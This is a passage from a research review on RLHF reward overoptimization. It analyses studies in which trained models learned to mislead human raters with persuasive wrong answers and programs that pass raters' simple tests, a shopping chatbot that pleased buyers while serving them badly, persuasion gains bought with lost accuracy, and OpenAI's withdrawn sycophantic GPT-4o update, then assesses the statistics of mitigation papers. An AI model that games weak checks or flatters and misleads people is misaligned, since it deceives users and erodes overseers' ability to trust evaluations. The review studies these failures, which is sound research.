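### Two tasks with known answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect on tasks where they already knew which answers were right. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, about 34 per problem.

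The team trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest benchmark tests, because raters in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

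Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through a freelancing site, judged the question-answering models. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but at 250 words a minute they could read only about a fifth of a typical passage in that time. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. None of the raters knew which model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

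| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rate in the last column covers only questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, so a change in which questions were hard can't explain its rise.

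The change in approval is a poor measure of how much raters' judgment deteriorated. If programming correctness had not changed, nearly all of the 14.3-point rise in approval would come from raters approving more wrong programs. By the same reasoning, wrong approvals in the first setting rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5. These errors partly offset each other in the approval rate, so the setting with the smallest rise in approval had the largest rise in error.

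Suppose raters prefer an answer they would approve to one they would reject, and otherwise choose at random. The win rate is then 50% plus half the difference in approval rates. The programming result would become a win rate of about 57% for a model that was barely more correct, which about 500 independent judgments would reliably detect. Raters comparing programs side by side might judge more accurately, because two programs that produce different outputs usually can't both be right.

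### How the raters went wrong

The raters appear to have tried at least as hard on the trained models' answers. In the programming task they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed those tests. One passed all four tests a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters found them harder to follow and relied more on testing.

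In the question-answering task, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. The starting model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other, which raters noticed easily. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers.

When Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, correctness rose, but raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model received no reward for its explanations, which were often unconvincing and left raters unsure. Human ratings can therefore understate a real improvement, as well as suggest one that did not occur.

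The statistical evidence is stronger for question answering than for programming. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two question-answering settings, with a p-value of 0.003 in each. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors, but with so few programmers the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The team counted "unsure" as a rejection, so some of the new false positives may come from raters who moved from unsure to fairly confident.

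### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model saw only the beginning of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model did not see the story at all, so the policy could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

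The critics reran training with the general reward model, but they gave both models the full story and replaced the original language model with a newer one that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues then shortened the stories again but kept the new model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. That doesn't fit well with their claim that the missing text entirely explains the pattern, since the new model or the new prompts were enough to remove it. A model's arguments could also become more persuasive while accuracy stays flat, and they did not test any of these models on people.

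Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out on purpose, because real raters with limited time can't check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this choice and describes the training as standard practice. The objection is convincing. A developer might well use raters who are short on time, but would be unlikely to train a model to answer questions about text it wasn't given.

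The critique affects what the experiment shows about training more than what it shows about raters. People made more mistakes on the trained models' answers, regardless of why the models had learned to write them. The experiment is good evidence that a panel's error rate can rise when the reward favors convincing answers and carries little information about whether they are correct, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much the rate would rise in ordinary training.

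The programming result is less open to this criticism because its reward came from running the code. But the training setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs that are harder to check. The critics did not rerun this training, so how much the setup contributed to the result is unknown.

### Other experiments

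Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar failure with a shopping chatbot. They trained two versions on ratings from a language model, which rated one version immediately after each conversation and the other after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. Then 200 people, about 100 per version, asked the chatbots about products whose features were hidden and decided whether to buy.

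| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 when someone bought a product that failed their requirement and 0 when they bought nothing. When they bought a suitable product, utility was higher the less they overpaid. An evaluator relying on the immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots equally good. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and it compared two trained models rather than one model before and after training. In simulations, however, immediate satisfaction rose during training on immediate ratings while true utility fell.

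Raters can also get worse at judging when the reward is accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. This failure differs from the one in the programming task because the model really had improved.

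In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's political opinion. At each turn, chatbots generated at least 12 replies and sent the highest-scoring one. With open-source models, this moved opinions 2.32 percentage points further on average. Factual accuracy systematically fell across the training and prompting methods that increased persuasion. The study shows that selecting replies for their effect on people can make a model both more persuasive and less accurate, but it doesn't measure judging errors because the participants weren't acting as raters.

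The effect was smaller, about 0.6 points, for models that their developers had already trained extensively. The researchers suggest that those models' replies varied less, giving the reward model fewer distinct options. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that RLHF raised both satisfaction ratings and the frequency of misleading language, such as unverified claims, but it does not measure whether people recognized that language as misleading.

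None of these experiments repeats the human part of Wen and colleagues' study with the training problems fixed. Doing so would be the most useful next test, because it could show how much rater error rises when a model has a fair chance to learn the right answers.

### An update that users liked

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a deployed GPT-4o update even though a user test had been favorable and the company's automated evaluations had generally looked good. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems.

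The remaining warning sign was the expert testers' unease. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of subjective impressions alone. It gave more weight to the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision.

The full release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal.

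A single case is enough to show that a favorable test on real users doesn't rule out such a failure, but not how often this happens. The company published no figures from the test, so outsiders can't tell how large the apparent gain was. The case also doesn't show that users became worse at judging as training went on. They may have liked flattery just as much before and simply received more of it after the update.

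The case is also only weak evidence that expert unease should generally count for more than user tests. Testers may have had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well, and nobody would have written about those publicly. To know how much to trust such doubts, a developer would need a record of each one and what happened afterward. OpenAI has nonetheless said that it will block launches over behavior problems based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

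### When raters can check

Better information can remove much of the effect. In the shopping study, the two chatbots' ratings differed by 0.05 points before buyers learned what they had bought and by 1.06 points afterward. The people and the conversations were the same, so most of the difference was missing at first because buyers couldn't yet have known what they had bought. For many products and decisions, people don't learn the outcomes as quickly or clearly.

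More time probably helps too, but none of these studies shows by how much. Groups of three to five people determined the correct answers in the passage task by reading without a time limit, so careful readers can answer such questions. But Wen and colleagues did not show untimed readers the trained model's arguments. They say the effects of time limits and rater ability still need study.

Tools help only if raters use them to run checks that the model hasn't learned to pass. The programmers could run code, yet their error rate rose by more than 14 points. They wrote a few simple tests, much like the ones the model had learned to pass. The full benchmark tests would have caught every wrong program, because a program counted as wrong in the experiment if it failed any of them. For an ordinary program, someone first has to write a test suite that thorough.

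Another approach is to make the answers easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded solutions for being correct and for convincing a much smaller model, which they trained to catch deliberately misleading solutions. By the end, people judged the solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's, and the model solved substantially more problems than at the start, though fewer than the version trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a method aimed at avoiding that loss in performance, in which a second model rewrites finished solutions in a checkable form. The paper leaves human evaluation to future work.

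### Measuring rater error with known answers

Tasks with known answers are the best way to measure rater error because the answers don't come from the raters, so researchers can detect even the mistakes that all raters share. Researchers can also count wrong approvals separately from wrong rejections, which an overall approval rate combines.

A team needs to run the check separately on each checkpoint, using that checkpoint's own wrong answers, because error rates measured on the starting model would miss any increase that came with optimization. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 48%, a panel needs about 150 independently judged wrong answers from each checkpoint. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,840 from each, although that smaller rise would still add 2.5 percentage points to the approval rate if half of all answers were wrong.

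Most chatbot requests have no answer key, and raters of open-ended answers respond partly to quality. If training makes an explanation clearer, some of the increase in approval is a true gain, but no test suite can measure how much. So the programming study's 14-point rise in error can't simply be subtracted from a chatbot's win rate.

Raters seem to make similar mistakes on open-ended answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators skimmed fluent answers, filled in gaps and had trouble spotting contradictions. They rarely marked a model down for offering related information when it couldn't answer the question. The study doesn't track these habits over training, but a policy could learn to exploit all of them.

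The deliberately damaged answers suggested earlier can serve as a partial answer key for open-ended tasks. *EduPanel* (2026) altered some of an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the alterations (29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the unaltered ratings.

Raters' lower detection rate for small errors matters if optimization makes errors subtler. Suppose 20% of an early checkpoint's answers contain a large error, and 30% of a later checkpoint's contain a small one. With the detection rates from *EduPanel*, and false alarms on 10% of sound answers, raters would object to about 19% of the early answers and 16% of the later ones. The later checkpoint would look better even though it had 50% more answers with errors.

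Planted errors therefore have to resemble the ones a policy makes, and a team can only imitate the kinds it has already found. The independent checker suggested for comparing expert and lay panels can also help. If it checks the factual claims in answers from each checkpoint, the team can see whether raters accept more of the false ones as training continues. This would not catch flattery or a missing warning, because an answer can have either fault even when every claim in it is true.

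## Published mitigation claims set against the noise floor

Of eight papers that propose remedies for overoptimization, only one reports human judgments in its main text, and its single annotator was one of its authors. Each paper changes the reward model or the training procedure and compares the result with at least one existing method. One paper is from 2024 and the rest are from 2025 and 2026. They are a convenience sample, so they can't show how common it is to leave out human judgments.

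### Eight remedies and their judges

The earliest of the eight is Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. An answer that exploits a flaw in one model may still get a low score from the others, so they scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by

mean score − λ × variance of the scores

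where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, both versions stopped the gold score from falling, even after the team flipped a quarter of the training labels. In reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty.

Three other early methods changed the reward model. ODIN learns separate scores for quality and length, InfoRM limits how much information the reward model keeps about an answer, and WARM averages the weights of several reward models.

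Later tests of these early methods gave mixed results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found that the gold score fell with ODIN during reinforcement learning on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried an ensemble on summarization and got a win rate of 6%, below the starting model's 16%. But they used three smaller reward models instead of five full-sized ones, so this was not an exact replication.

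Two of the newer remedies also change the reward model. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain it on the same labels, giving more weight to response pairs that the current policy is likely to produce, to keep it accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues propose SMORM, which trains one model both to predict preferences and to score separate qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

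The others change how the policy learns. Reinforcement learning usually makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt, and less likely if it is below. Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would reverse the direction of that update, and give less weight to answers where that change is tiny. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second KL penalty, so the policy stays near its most recent version as well as its starting point.

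*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies training in rounds, in which the reward model learns from the policy's latest answers. Its method lowers the scores of answers that the reward model seems to overrate. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators. The eighth paper, by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, reported the 0.16 gain in gold score described earlier.

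| Paper | Judge | Judge also labeled the training data? | Test prompts | Length control in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Reward model | Yes | 1,000 | None described |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano | Yes | Missing from main text | Shortened chatbot data |
| Zhang and colleagues (SMORM) | Reward model | No | 1,000 | None described |
| Ono and colleagues | Reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano | Yes | Missing from main text | None described |
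| He and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-5.1 | No | 1,000 | In one benchmark |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | No | 817 | None described |
| Han and colleagues | One author, plus automatic measures | No | 30 for the author | Not applicable |

The order in which two answers are shown can affect which one a person or an LLM judge prefers, but it doesn't matter when a reward model scores one answer at a time. None of the papers reports in its main text whether the team randomized that order. Only one paper used human judgments, and they came from a single rater, so none can report how often human raters agreed.

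When the judge also labeled the training data, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the test can't detect flaws in the judge's preferences.

### One annotator and 30 prompts

Han and colleagues trained an image generator to render requested text, such as "Elevation 8000 Feet" on a signpost. The reward came from software that reads only the text in an image, so the generator could raise its score while its pictures got worse. Their method, ThermoDPO, adds a term that keeps the generator close to the preferred images in its training data.

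One author compared ThermoDPO's images with those of each rival method on the first 30 test prompts, judging text accuracy and visual quality separately, with ties allowed. The paper reports that ThermoDPO generally did better on visual quality and remained competitive on text accuracy, but gives the percentages only in a chart.

With 30 judgments and no ties, the noise floor is about 30 points, so a method would need to win roughly 80% of comparisons in the long run to be detected reliably. Ties would raise the floor, and so does relying on one person. Even a correlation of 0.02 between judgments by the same rater would make these 30 equivalent to about 19 independent ones and raise the floor for viewers in general to 37 points. The paper doesn't report whether the interface hid which method had made each image. An author might recognize a method's style anyway, and the noise floor doesn't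 account for that bias.

The comparison is still useful as a check on a large failure. Automatic measures that played no part in training point the same way:

| Measure | Starting model | FlowDPO | ThermoDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy (used for training) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Match between image and prompt | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Predicted human preference | 8.68 | 6.83 | 9.46 |

FlowDPO, a standard training method for this kind of generator, improved the text but damaged the rest of the image, while ThermoDPO avoided the damage. The paper prints sample images, so readers can judge the difference themselves. Asking about visual quality separately was a good choice because the reward did not measure it. The paper also discloses who the annotator was, so readers can discount the result accordingly.

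The evidence that ThermoDPO beats its closer rivals is much weaker. ThermoDPO improved the average of four automatic measures by 16.0%, compared with 13.8% for FlowDPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training only on the preferred images improved the average by 13.1%, but beat ThermoDPO on every measure except text accuracy. Thirty judgments by one person aren't enough to show which of these methods is best.

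### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger human test. It introduces a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict which reward models produce chatbots that people prefer. It does not test a remedy for overoptimization.

Nine popular reward models were each used to pick preferred and rejected answers to the same 8,000 prompts. A separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was then trained with DPO on each reward model's picks. For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena visitors compared the nine trained copies and three untuned Llama models without seeing their names. The visitors cast 12,190 votes, an average of about 190 for each pair of models.

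If none of those votes were ties, the noise floor for one pair would be 1.62/√190, or about 12 points. Pooling lowers it, because a comparison of A with B can also use votes between A and C and between C and B. Each indirect route counts half as much as a direct comparison because it contains two sets of random errors. With 12 models there are ten such routes, so the pooled data are equivalent to 1 + 10/2 = 6 times the direct votes, or about 1,140, which lowers the floor to 4.8 points.

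The published 95% intervals are narrower than this calculation implies. They give a pooled floor of about 23 points on the Arena's rating scale, which corresponds to a preference margin of 3.3 percentage points. Counting ties as half-wins could explain the difference, but only if about half of all votes were ties. The same adjustment would lower the floor for a single pair to about 8 percentage points.

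An Arena rating difference of d converts to a win rate as follows:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The best tuned model scored 1216 and the starting model 1178, which implies a win rate of 55.4%.

| Comparison | Human judgments | Noise floor | Margin | Clears the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues: ThermoDPO and one rival | 30 | 30 points or more | In a chart only | Unknown |
| Frick and colleagues: two tuned models, direct votes only | About 190 | 8–12 points | At most 6.3 points | No |
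| Frick and colleagues: best tuned model and starting model, pooled | 12,190 in all | 3.3–4.8 points | 5.4 points | Yes |
| Frick and colleagues: best and second-best tuned models, pooled | 12,190 in all | 3.3–4.8 points | 1.0 point | No |

The nine tuned models were so close that direct votes could not reliably separate even the best from the worst. But in the pooled votes, four of the nine scored significantly above the starting model, and the other five were statistically indistinguishable from it. Of the 36 pairs of tuned models, 23 differed by at least 14 Arena points, roughly the threshold for significance without correcting for the number of comparisons.

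None of the nine chatbots scored significantly below the starting model, but that doesn't rule out harm. The lowest scored 6 Arena points below it, and the data are compatible with a true preference margin of almost 3 points in the starting model's favor. The team trained only one chatbot per reward model, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. The main scores don't adjust for length, and votes on visitors' own prompts don't provide an agreement rate. Some of the researchers had helped develop the two top-ranked reward models, but voters couldn't see the names, which makes that less of a concern.

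The votes also provide a check on RewardBench, a widely used automatic benchmark for reward models. The nine reward models' rankings on RewardBench correlated negatively with the human rankings of the chatbots they were used to train. Their accuracy at predicting individual human votes was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.77, but with only nine models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

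### What validating an LLM judge can show

The same project tested LLM judges against human votes on 20 publicly available models. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports that the best combination of judges matched 69% of individual votes on hard prompts, excluding ties, while a baseline that scores answers by length matched 60%.

The judges did much better at ranking whole models, with a rank correlation of 0.97, because many errors on individual pairs average out. But the 20 models ranged from versions of GPT-4 to a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Ranking such different models well doesn't show that a judge can rank two methods applied to the same starting model.

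Validation against human labels also can't establish accuracy beyond those labels. Suppose people choose the truly better of two answers 84% of the time and an LLM judge matches 69% of their choices. The judge's accuracy could then be anywhere from 53% to 85%. It is 53% if the judge repeats all of their mistakes, because 16 of the 69 points are then shared errors. It is 85% if the judge repeats none of them, because it is then right on the full 69% and also on the 16% that people got wrong.

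A higher match rate narrows this range but doesn't remove the problem, because a judge that copied every human label, including the mistakes, would have a higher match rate than one that was always right.

With an answer key, researchers can check whether a judge picks the correct answer, which human labels can't establish. Frick and colleagues gave judges pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had matched about 67% of human votes on hard prompts, chose the correct answer in 86% of mathematics pairs but 54% of Python programming pairs. The length baseline chose the correct program 31% of the time. A team that used either one as its judge would learn little about whether its policy's programs worked.

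Most of this validation data also comes from models not trained against the judge, so a team would still have to check the judge on answers from its own policy.

### Gains that a small panel could check

Most of the papers did not test their claims with human judges, but we can estimate how many human judgments a test would need. Several report two methods' win rates against the same reference answers. The Bradley-Terry model converts these into an expected direct win rate by subtracting one method's log-odds from the other's. For example, win rates of 21% and 60% have log-odds of −1.32 and 0.41. The difference of 1.73 implies that the second method would win about 85% of direct comparisons.

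| Claim | Win rates against the reference | Expected direct win rate | Judgments needed | Needed if raters agree 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues, summaries, 1B model | 21.0% → 60.0% | 85% | 22 | 47 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summaries, 1B model | 62.9% → 73.6% | 62% | 180 | 390 |
| Ono and colleagues, summaries, 3B model | 89.9% → 91.2% | 53.8% | 1,830 | 3,970 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, chatbot answers, 1.5B model | 67.6% → 69.5% | 52.2% | 5,420 | 11,800 |
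| He and colleagues, harmless dialogue, 7B model | 85.5% → 85.8% | 50.7% | 55,000 | 119,000 |

These figures depend on the assumptions that people share the automated judge's preferences and that one score can summarize each model's strength. The last column also depends on treating the judge's preferences as true quality and all human disagreement as independent mistakes.

The first two claims would be easy to check. At AlpacaFarm's price of $0.25 per pair, 47 judgments would cost about $12 and 390 about $98, not counting a separate check for length bias.

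Ono and colleagues' chatbot experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model is the clearest case of a prevented collapse. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while their method raised it to 48.6%. In their small summarization model, ordinary training raised the gold score and then lowered it. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but their method's final score was higher than that peak.

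With a very weak KL penalty, the gold score also collapsed under the paper's method. On summaries from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a rival method reached 78.3%, compared with 66.0% for the paper's method and 66.9% for ordinary training.

In a direct comparison by Gauthier and colleagues, one version of their method won 440 comparisons, lost 256 and tied 121 against ordinary training in rounds. Excluding ties, its win rate was 63.2%, which exceeds 50% by well over the 6-point noise floor for 696 decisive judgments. But this version consults the source of the preference labels whenever it selects an answer, which would be expensive if those labels came from people.

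Other papers report gains that can't be converted into a preference margin. Coste and colleagues improved the final gold score by up to about 75% when the training labels were noisy, while Zhang and colleagues show SMORM's advantage only as curves of gold scores. Both report that the decline in gold score shrank or disappeared, which a human panel could test by comparing responses from an early checkpoint with responses from a late one.

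### Gains too small to establish

The version of Gauthier and colleagues' method that doesn't need extra labels won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. Excluding ties, it won 54.6% of the time. That is 4.6 points above an even split, which is within the 7.7-point noise floor for 443 decisive judgments. The paper reports a p-value of 0.029 from a test that looks only for improvement, but a test that also looks for harm gives about 0.06. With this many ties, reliably detecting a 4.6-point margin would take about 2,260 comparisons.

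As judged by GPT-4-Turbo, He and colleagues' method had an average win rate of 92.4% against the starting model across three tasks, compared with 85.2% for the strongest rival. Most of the difference came from summarization (98.3% against 83.0%), and on harmless dialogue the two methods were only 0.3 points apart. A small human panel could check the summarization gain, but no realistic panel could check a 0.3-point difference.

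An overall gain can also be large when the part that matters most is small. In a single-run experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6% and their full method 71.7%. Most of that gain came from changing only the policy from which they measured KL divergence, which gave 67.5% with the old reward model. Retraining the reward model, the paper's main idea, therefore accounts for at most about 4 points here. Detecting the difference between the 67.5% and 71.7% policies would take about 1,070 human judgments.

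Some of the reported gains are probably also inflated. Ono et al. chose each method's settings by win rate under the gold model, then reported win rates from that same model. He et al. report the best checkpoint for each method. Applying the same rule to every method makes the comparison fairer, but methods whose results vary more across checkpoints or settings still benefit more.

Variation between training runs adds uncertainty that more judgments can't reduce. In Ono and colleagues' test of 2.8-billion-parameter models, ordinary training averaged 63.6% over three runs and their method averaged 72.0%, with standard deviations of 6.5 and 4.2 points. About 290 human judgments could be enough to detect this 8.4-point difference between two particular models. But with only three runs per method, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so chance variation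 in training could plausibly explain it.

For the 3-billion-parameter models, the gain was 1.3 points and the standard deviations were 2.3 and 0.8. Even with a perfect judge, the team would need about 37 training runs of each method to detect a true gain of that size reliably.
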